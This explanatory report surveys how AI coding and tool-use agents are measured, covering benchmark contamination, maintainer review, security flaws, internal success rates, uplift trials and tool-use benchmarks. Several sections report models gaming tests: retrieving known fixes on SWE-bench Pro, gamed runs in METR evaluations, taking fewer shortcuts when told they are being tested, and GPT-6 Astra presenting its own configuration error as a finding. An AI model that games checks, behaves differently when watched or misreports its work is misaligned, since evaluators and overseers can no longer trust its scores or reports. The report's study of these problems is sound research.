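In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often models retrieve the known fix for a benchmark problem. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. When Jain closed the main routes to the answers and ran the benchmark again, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

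These figures suggest that Opus 4.8 often looked up answers it didn't need. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score (63% of 87.1), but closing the routes lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks unaided. Repeating the worst-case calculation with the lower score of 73.0%, or 534 passes on 731 tasks, leaves at least 285 passes on tasks the engineers counted as sound, which is 59% of the sound tasks. That figure allows for both broken tasks and looked-up answers, but not for answers the model remembered from training.

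Training can produce this behaviour quickly. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside. Its score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, and the team discovered that the task files still contained the answers.

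Models also search for existing answers when none are available. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested eight models from Chinese developers on 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. The tasks came from a private collection that doesn't overlap with the public benchmarks, and Gui removed the official fixes and cut off network access. Nearly every model still tried to find the official fix on some tasks, mainly the hardest, though these attempts couldn't raise its score.

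Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison and found essentially no such attempts, although Jain had caught the same model retrieving fixes in most of its successful runs. In Jain's set-up, the agent could use the web and change files, while in Gui's it could only read the project and propose a plan. Jain also found that attempts increased when the model was instructed to keep working without stopping. A gaming rate measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

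Jain attributes the behaviour to growing ability, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro when the routes were closed. Gui instead considers it a habit that models learn from training tasks with leaked answers. Gui didn't test this by training a model, but Jain's figures support it. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 lost 7.5 points when the answers were sealed off and Opus 4.6 lost 0.3, although Opus 4.6 scored higher without them. A difference in training could explain why the weaker model lost more, which ability alone can't.

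Test gaming can distort time horizons even more than pass rates. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more gaming than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted gamed runs as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting gamed runs as failures is cautious but can understate the horizon, because a model that games a task might have been able to solve it honestly, as Opus 4.8 often could.

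Some of the newest models game tests much less. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests models in 25 scenarios where a shortcut is available. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

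A model may take few shortcuts in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same thing made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, tests that models can recognise will underestimate how often they take shortcuts in ordinary coding work.

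### What maintainers think of code that passes

Even when a model solves a task honestly, the tests cover only part of what a project needs. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. They covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

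Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests, even allowing for disagreement among reviewers.

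The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were badly written, for instance too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the software. Some didn't fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests meant to check it. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer changes that failed the tests and more that were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was considerably weaker in this respect than the Anthropic models.

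The reasons for rejection don't all matter equally for misuse. A maintainer has to work with a change for years, but someone who wants a program to run once has little reason to care about its style. Both need the program to do its job. The 24-point gap includes rejections for style as well as for code that doesn't work, so it overstates how much the test score exaggerates a model's usefulness for one-off programs.

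METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and got no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. The study favoured the models in one respect, because METR told the maintainers not to mark a change down for lacking its own tests.

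METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, which OpenAI's audit gives reason to doubt. Maintainers reviewed 31 such changes across 27 tasks and found a valid repair for only one task. This suggests that wrongly rejected repairs are less common than the audit implies, but METR didn't choose the 31 changes at random, and the sample is too small to rule out a much higher rate.

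The difference looks much larger when converted into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Both numbers are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extend the curve beyond them. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, points out in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that models soon close even a tenfold gap if their ability doubles every three to six months. At that rate, a sixfold gap would close in 8 to 16 months.

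Becker's argument holds only if maintainers' acceptance improves as fast as test scores. In the study, acceptance improved by 9.6 points a year less, but this result is weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. The study therefore supports a large gap between test scores and acceptance for the models of 2024 and 2025, but it can't show whether the gap has since widened or closed.

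### Working code with security holes

Ordinary testing can easily miss security flaws, because a program can do everything the user asked and still be open to attack. For example, a document importer might handle normal files correctly but let a specially prepared file write to parts of the computer it should never reach.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested how often agents avoid such flaws when nobody mentions security. The team, partly from Alibaba, started with 150 known vulnerabilities in real software. For each one, it removed some of the code and asked an agent to write the missing part from a description of what it should do. Each task had three versions, with the agent writing a function, whole files or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the result worked and whether an attack on the original flaw succeeded. The team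 kept a task only if the corrected human code passed both sets of tests.

The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. Somewhere between 66% and 73% of the Fable 5 agent's working programs therefore failed the security tests. Letting an agent take more steps didn't make its code more secure. The agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated rule, such as who may see which data.

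Wu and colleagues deliberately chose places where a serious mistake is possible, and favoured the harder ones, so their figure of a quarter is not an estimate of how much AI-written code is secure. Human programmers had made that mistake in every original project, so the result also doesn't show that models write less secure code than people. In other tests the share of insecure programs is lower but still large. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), attacks succeed against around half of the correct programs in the BaxBench benchmark. The review also describes an experiment in which participants who had an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that it was secure.

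Part of the problem is that agents imitate existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports experiments that gave agents the same tasks in projects with either secure or insecure code. The agents copied flaws from the insecure code into their own. Instructions could change how often this happened but didn't prevent it. When asked to review their code, the agents often identified the flaws and traced them to the code they had copied, so they evidently had some of the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it while writing. A separate security review might therefore catch many of the flaws, but a score from a single attempt doesn't measure that.

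For a company that runs AI-written software, these security flaws can cancel the benefit of getting it quickly. They are much less of an obstacle to someone who writes a program to cause harm, because a short-lived tool may never be attacked. A low security score is therefore not a reason to expect less misuse.

### Benchmarks meant to replace the faulty ones

OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, instead of tasks collected automatically from old projects, but it didn't name a successor to SWE-bench Pro. Others are trying to repair existing benchmarks. Gui mentions SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers removed leftover traces of the answers and hidden tests.

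Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June 2026 because some models copied the known fixes. It switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. With the change, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76, passing Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The Decoder reports that Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the ranking.

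FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to measure what the maintainers in METR's study were judging. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what a change must do to be acceptable. The company says that wrong solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-bench Pro. To limit test gaming, the benchmark gives a score of zero to runs that consult a known solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

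The task descriptions leave out more than those in most benchmarks. A description might mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough programmer would fix both. A model can work this out from the code, unlike the hidden function name in the pylint task. A solution that misses an essential requirement gets zero, and any other gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

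Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) reports top scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The scores are weighted, so they are not shares of tasks solved, but they show that current models still often miss maintainers' standards on large changes, which METR's study of older models could not establish. The new version also separates models more clearly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and is almost 28 points behind on version 2.0. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how the benchmark ranks its competitors.

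Another way to prevent contamination is to use code that has never been public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on private software licensed from businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so a single faulty one could shift a score by up to ten points. Outsiders also can't inspect the private code for faults the way OpenAI's reviewers inspected the public tasks of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

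## How models perform on work that people need done

Even a benchmark built on private code uses tasks prepared for testing, with a written description and a fixed scoring method. Employees' tasks seldom come in that form. In 2026 OpenAI began to publish how often coding agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them, and the rates are much lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. GPT-6 Astra completes about half of the METR tasks that take a person a working week.

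### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents

The figures come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how coding agents affect the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
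|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended on the kind of task at least as much as on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its output to users.

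Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes this last figure as agents failing 75% of the time, but the 75% also includes tasks that an agent finished after getting stuck and being corrected by a researcher. Such cases are common. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so people and agents together had completed more than twice as many of these tasks as agents alone. The unaided rate therefore understates how useful an agent is to someone who can steer it.

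In the September edition, OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a human, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could skew the measured success rate. For example, if 30% of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

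The rise since March is also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. If they delegated only monitoring and serving code, and the agents never improved, the overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 47% as monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks. Something like this may have happened, since the September edition lists monitoring among the uses that grew notably between January and August.

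But researchers also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which lowers the success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual OpenAI Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this effect, because some three-hour tasks are harder than others. The success rate could therefore be biased in either direction.

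Some of the evidence for improvement doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took them over. Researchers appear to be getting answers from agents instead of colleagues.

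They also say they value the agents highly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. For that trade to break even, each remaining person would have to get about 1.7 times as much done with agents as without. But the choice was hypothetical, and people interviewed for the same report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

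### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Naam's case against METR's chart rests on these internal data and on similar figures that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compares the 80% horizons from these data with those that forecasters infer from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. When matched by model, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

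The internal horizons are very short, at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These follow from Naam's figures, which put the inferred horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

OpenAI's published rates give a similar result. METR's logistic curve, drawn through the two October rates at the logarithmic midpoints of their time bands (2.8 and 5.7 hours), reaches 80% at about 16 minutes and 50% at about 2.2 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra at 50% is roughly 40 hours, about 18 times as long. That gap is still large, but it is only about half of Naam's ratio and requires much less extrapolation from tasks of two to eight hours.

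Naam attributes the gap to the fact that benchmarks tend to use tasks a program can grade, which leaves out much real work, even in computer science. In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections: some real tasks are impossible, the ECI may be the wrong index, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't access, or to reproduce a result that was a mistake. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them, but they stay in a company's records. If 19% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 98.8% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the illustrative slope used earlier for METR's curve (β = 0.6), that requirement alone makes the 80% horizon 32 times shorter, almost exactly Naam's ratio for OpenAI. If 20% were impossible,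 the agent would have to succeed on all the others, so it would have no 80% horizon.

Nobody has published the actual share, and 19% is close to the highest value compatible with an 80% horizon. It seems unwise to assume the share is zero. In METR's maintainer study, reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, though the projects had already adopted all of them, so even competent people would fall short of 80% by some standards of real work.

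The 50% horizon is much less sensitive. The table shows what OpenAI's rates imply with and without the extreme assumption:

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | Doubling time | METR's 40 hours divided by October's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is possible | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 18 |
| 19% of tasks are impossible | 70 minutes | 4.0 hours | 4.0 months | 10 |

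These figures are rough because each curve passes through only two points, and changes in delegation also affect them. But impossible tasks clearly don't explain the whole gap. The growth is also faster than Naam's argument would suggest. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast, and the curves in the first row also show slow growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in the same seven months. Its doubling time of four or five months is not far from the 3.6 months that METR found on its own tasks.

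The objection about the index is valid for some of Naam's ratios. With β = 0.6, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the model-matched comparison implies a benchmark horizon of six to seven hours, so in that comparison the index agrees well with METR's direct measurement. The 26.7-hour figure is more than three times too long by METR's measurement, and the ratios of 133 and 177 contain the same error.

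A general index can also mislead about programming. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and 164 for software, and Claude Fable 5.1 164 overall and 167 for software. A horizon inferred from the overall score would be too long for GPT-6 Astra's software work and too short for Claude Fable 5.1's. Naam's comparison with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, avoids the index and gives ratios of 111 and 114. But that comparison tests a forecast, so it doesn't show whether METR measured existing models correctly.

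Anthropic has not published comparable data, so it is harder to tell whether the company is far ahead. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because of this definition and because Claude supplied some of the ratings.

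METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish what OpenAI publishes. Until it does, outsiders can't rule out that its staff get more from agents than OpenAI's staff do. A lead large enough to close the whole gap seems unlikely, because the two companies' public models score within a few points of each other.

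A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure task length could matter more than any of these explanations. METR uses the time a capable newcomer to a project would take, and Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. OpenAI defines length only as the time a human would take. If its estimates reflect researchers who know the company's systems, a two-hour task at OpenAI could count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, which would account for most or all of the 18-fold gap.

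Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's chart as showing how many hours of an employee's work a model can take over. But the comparison doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong, because an hour on METR's chart and an hour of an employee's work may differ by a factor of ten.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

OpenAI's rates show how often unaided work fails but little about how it fails. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own employees' regular work and examined the results in detail. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of these tests. The tasks fell into five categories and included graphic design, planning research projects and carrying out a pilot experiment. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would.

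Epoch's rubric for each task listed the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected everything the two models produced or sent it back for revision.

A model can score 65% on a rubric and still rarely complete a whole task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance on each. Real requirements are not independent, and the models probably met mostly the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

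The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In the pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output tokens too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. An experienced researcher would notice the mistake and could correct it quickly, but a beginner might well have believed the finding. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

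Newer models have not changed the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a November trial of six models on Epoch's work. None met the standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's capabilities index.

Models can sometimes meet this standard, however. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, its average score will understate how much of the original work they can do.

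### Whether people finish sooner with AI

Most of these failures came from agents working alone. METR has also run several trials of how much AI helps a person.

The first trial is now mainly of historical interest because every model discussed above is newer than the ones used in it. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on the others. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

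METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

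METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Withholding a few tasks on which AI saves a lot of time can hide most of its effect in a trial. Suppose a developer has seven ten-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and three tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten would take 130 hours without AI and 72.5 with it, a saving of 44%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 5%.

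METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. The size of the bias is uncertain because developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, and METR's first trial had shown that developers' estimates of that help could be quite wrong. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, so some people probably declined to take part for reasons unrelated to AI. Even so, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models materially speed up developers.

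Agents also made it hard to record how long developers spent on a task. If a developer gives an agent a task and does something else for 50 minutes, the time spent on the first task may be ten minutes or an hour, depending on whether those 50 minutes count. Some developers also chose different tasks once they had agents, so saving a lot of time could bring only a small gain in value. For example, an agent might take minutes to write documentation that would take a person a day, but that nobody would have paid a day's wages for. METR (2026) therefore asked separately, in a May survey, about speed and about how valuable the work was to the respondent's team or its leadership.

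The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids several of these problems. Every participant had the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data), so nobody could hold back a favourite task. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time, which didn't include time spent waiting for an agent.

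People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result comes from an early research note on a single task. The outcome was a script's running time, which a computer can measure, and models tend to do best on outcomes of that kind. The result also doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

The comparison between two models is still useful for judging misuse risk. When a company releases a new model, people can usually already use its predecessor, so a trial like this one estimates what the new model adds. To estimate what it adds for someone with little programming experience, METR would have to recruit beginners and give them a task in which they must recognise a wrong result themselves.

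## How reliably models call interfaces and chain actions

OpenAI's task records and Epoch AI's trials show how often agents finish a task, but give little detail on the individual actions. Tool-use benchmarks log every request an agent sends to another program. On these benchmarks, leading models now rarely choose the wrong tool or write a request the program can't read. They fail more often because they misread the task, stop too soon or draw a wrong conclusion from correct data.

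### Four skills behind one request

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to move a booking to the next day. The agent has to choose the interface that changes flights rather than the one that cancels them, and fill in parameters such as the booking number, the new flight and the card to charge. It also has to make the calls in the right order, looking up the booking and the fare before it changes anything. If the airline's system rejects the card, the agent has to notice the error and repair it, for instance by asking for another card.

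An agent can have one of these skills without the others. For example, it may write a correctly formatted request with the wrong booking number, and the airline's system will carry it out. Sometimes an agent should make no call. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes When2Call, a test in which a model must decide whether to use a tool, ask a follow-up question or do neither.

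Two projects from 2023 shaped the early research. Schick and colleagues trained Toolformer to insert calls to tools, such as a calculator and a search engine, into its own text. They generated many possible calls and trained the model on those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained Gorilla to write calls to a large collection of machine-learning APIs. Early benchmarks checked whether a model could write a valid call, while later ones check whether an agent completes a whole task.

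### Checking the call itself

The Gorilla team also built the standard test of single calls, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It gives a model a request and a set of function descriptions, then grades the call the model writes. The grader turns the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from each argument. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method allows for differences in order and formatting but requires the right type of value. A call to a weather function could name the unit before the city and still pass, but it would fail if it gave a number where the function needs text. The grader doesn't have to run the functions, so the method extends to thousands of them. In some tasks no function fits the request, and the model passes by not calling any.

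Patil and colleagues found that the best models of the time excelled at single calls but had trouble with memory and long series of decisions. The current version of the leaderboard gives these harder skills most of the weight. LLM Reference's *BFCL* lists 40% for agentic tasks such as web search, 30% for multi-turn conversations, and 10% for each of three simpler categories. The highest score in its October 2026 table is 77.5, recorded in April, so it doesn't reflect the newest models. A model could score 77.5 with 95% in the simpler categories and only 70% in the others.

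### A simulated customer and a written policy

In real work, users rarely supply every parameter. The *τ²-Bench* results page from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models, describes a run by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model's first action was a correctly formatted request to change a reservation the customer had never mentioned, for a passenger called John Doe who didn't exist.

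The benchmark family behind this example tests whether an agent can find out what it needs while following rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a written policy and tools for reading and changing a company's database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The original benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

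In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her hidden instructions are to ask for both amounts and choose whichever option saves more money. They also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

To solve the task, the agent has to find the customer's order, look up the cheapest pet bed and chair, and work out that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. It should tell her both figures and ask her to confirm. Then it has to call the return function with the right order number, item number and credit card.

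A program checks that the final database shows the return of the bottle and no other change, and that the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent gets 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, so it fails if it makes the right return but never mentions the value of the exchange. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by making the return without asking for confirmation.

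In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Later versions of the benchmark were harder. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added technical support for phone customers, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them. Agents scored significantly lower than when they controlled everything themselves. *τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company that created the series, added banking tasks and spoken conversations. Voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks over noisy phone lines, compared with about 85% for reasoning models working in text.

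The banking tasks are the hardest for text agents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the bank's rules over 698 documents and mentions 51 of the tools only there, so the agent must find those tools before it can use them. A customer who has lost a wallet may ask the agent to freeze a card when the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. The average task needs 9.5 tool calls. In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks. When the team gave agents the relevant documents directly, the best score was still 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty.

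Scores have since roughly doubled. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed closely by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. On the older airline tasks, GPT-5.1 ranked first in OpenRouter's November results with 80.0%. The top 57 of those 141 entries are within seven points of each other, so the test no longer separates strong models well.

### Real servers and whole desktops

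*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on working software instead of a simulated company. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the shared standard for connecting models to tools. The requests never name a tool. On average, each task offers the agent about 15 tools, of which it needs about four.

In one task, the agent must find the abstract of a paper on advertising and details of the user's most successful advertising campaign. An older model, GLM 4.5, found the paper but looked for the campaign in a database about construction companies and reported that there was no such data. GPT-5 found the campaigns in another database and noticed that three were tied for first place. Another model grades the final answer against a list of facts, with half marks for partly correct ones, and the agent passes if it earns 75% of the marks.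 GLM 4.5 got two of the five facts and failed.

Scale AI, which developed the benchmark, ranks Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first with 88.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 87.2%, though the scores are too close to separate given the margins of error. GPT-5.1, which leads OpenRouter's airline ranking, scored only 50.1% on this benchmark. Half of its failures came from errors in tool use, most often not calling a tool at all. The airline tasks evidently don't test this weakness well.

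Many programs have no API, so an agent must operate them through the screen. OSWorld measures this skill. As *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains, each task starts from a saved copy of a desktop, with particular files and windows open. The agent receives screenshots and sends clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes. At the end, a script checks whether the computer is in the required state.

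On the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, agents now score above the human baseline of 72.4% that gentic.news lists. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and a more specialised agent system at 90.2%. But success on OSWorld doesn't always carry over to other desktop software. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model that scored 52.3% on OSWorld, completed only 5.7% of a new set of desktop tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 68.3%.

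OSWorld's tasks are also short, taking an agent fewer than 30 steps on average, compared with more than 250 in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The newer benchmark has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026 the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them in full and had an average partial score of 54.8%. Steel.dev, a site that collects results, now lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% in full and a partial score of 77.9%, although Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a partial score of 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task.

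### Succeeding every time

A company that puts an agent in charge of refunds needs it to handle the same request correctly every day. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, so its single-attempt success rate is 80%. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten runs, and 70 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%. The corresponding pass@4, which requires only one success in four, is 100%, because there are only two failures.

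When assessing misuse risk, pass@k is the relevant measure if a person can discard failed attempts in private, while pass^k is the better guide if each attempt is visible to others or irreversible.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, including the airline tasks. They found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. They measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36.

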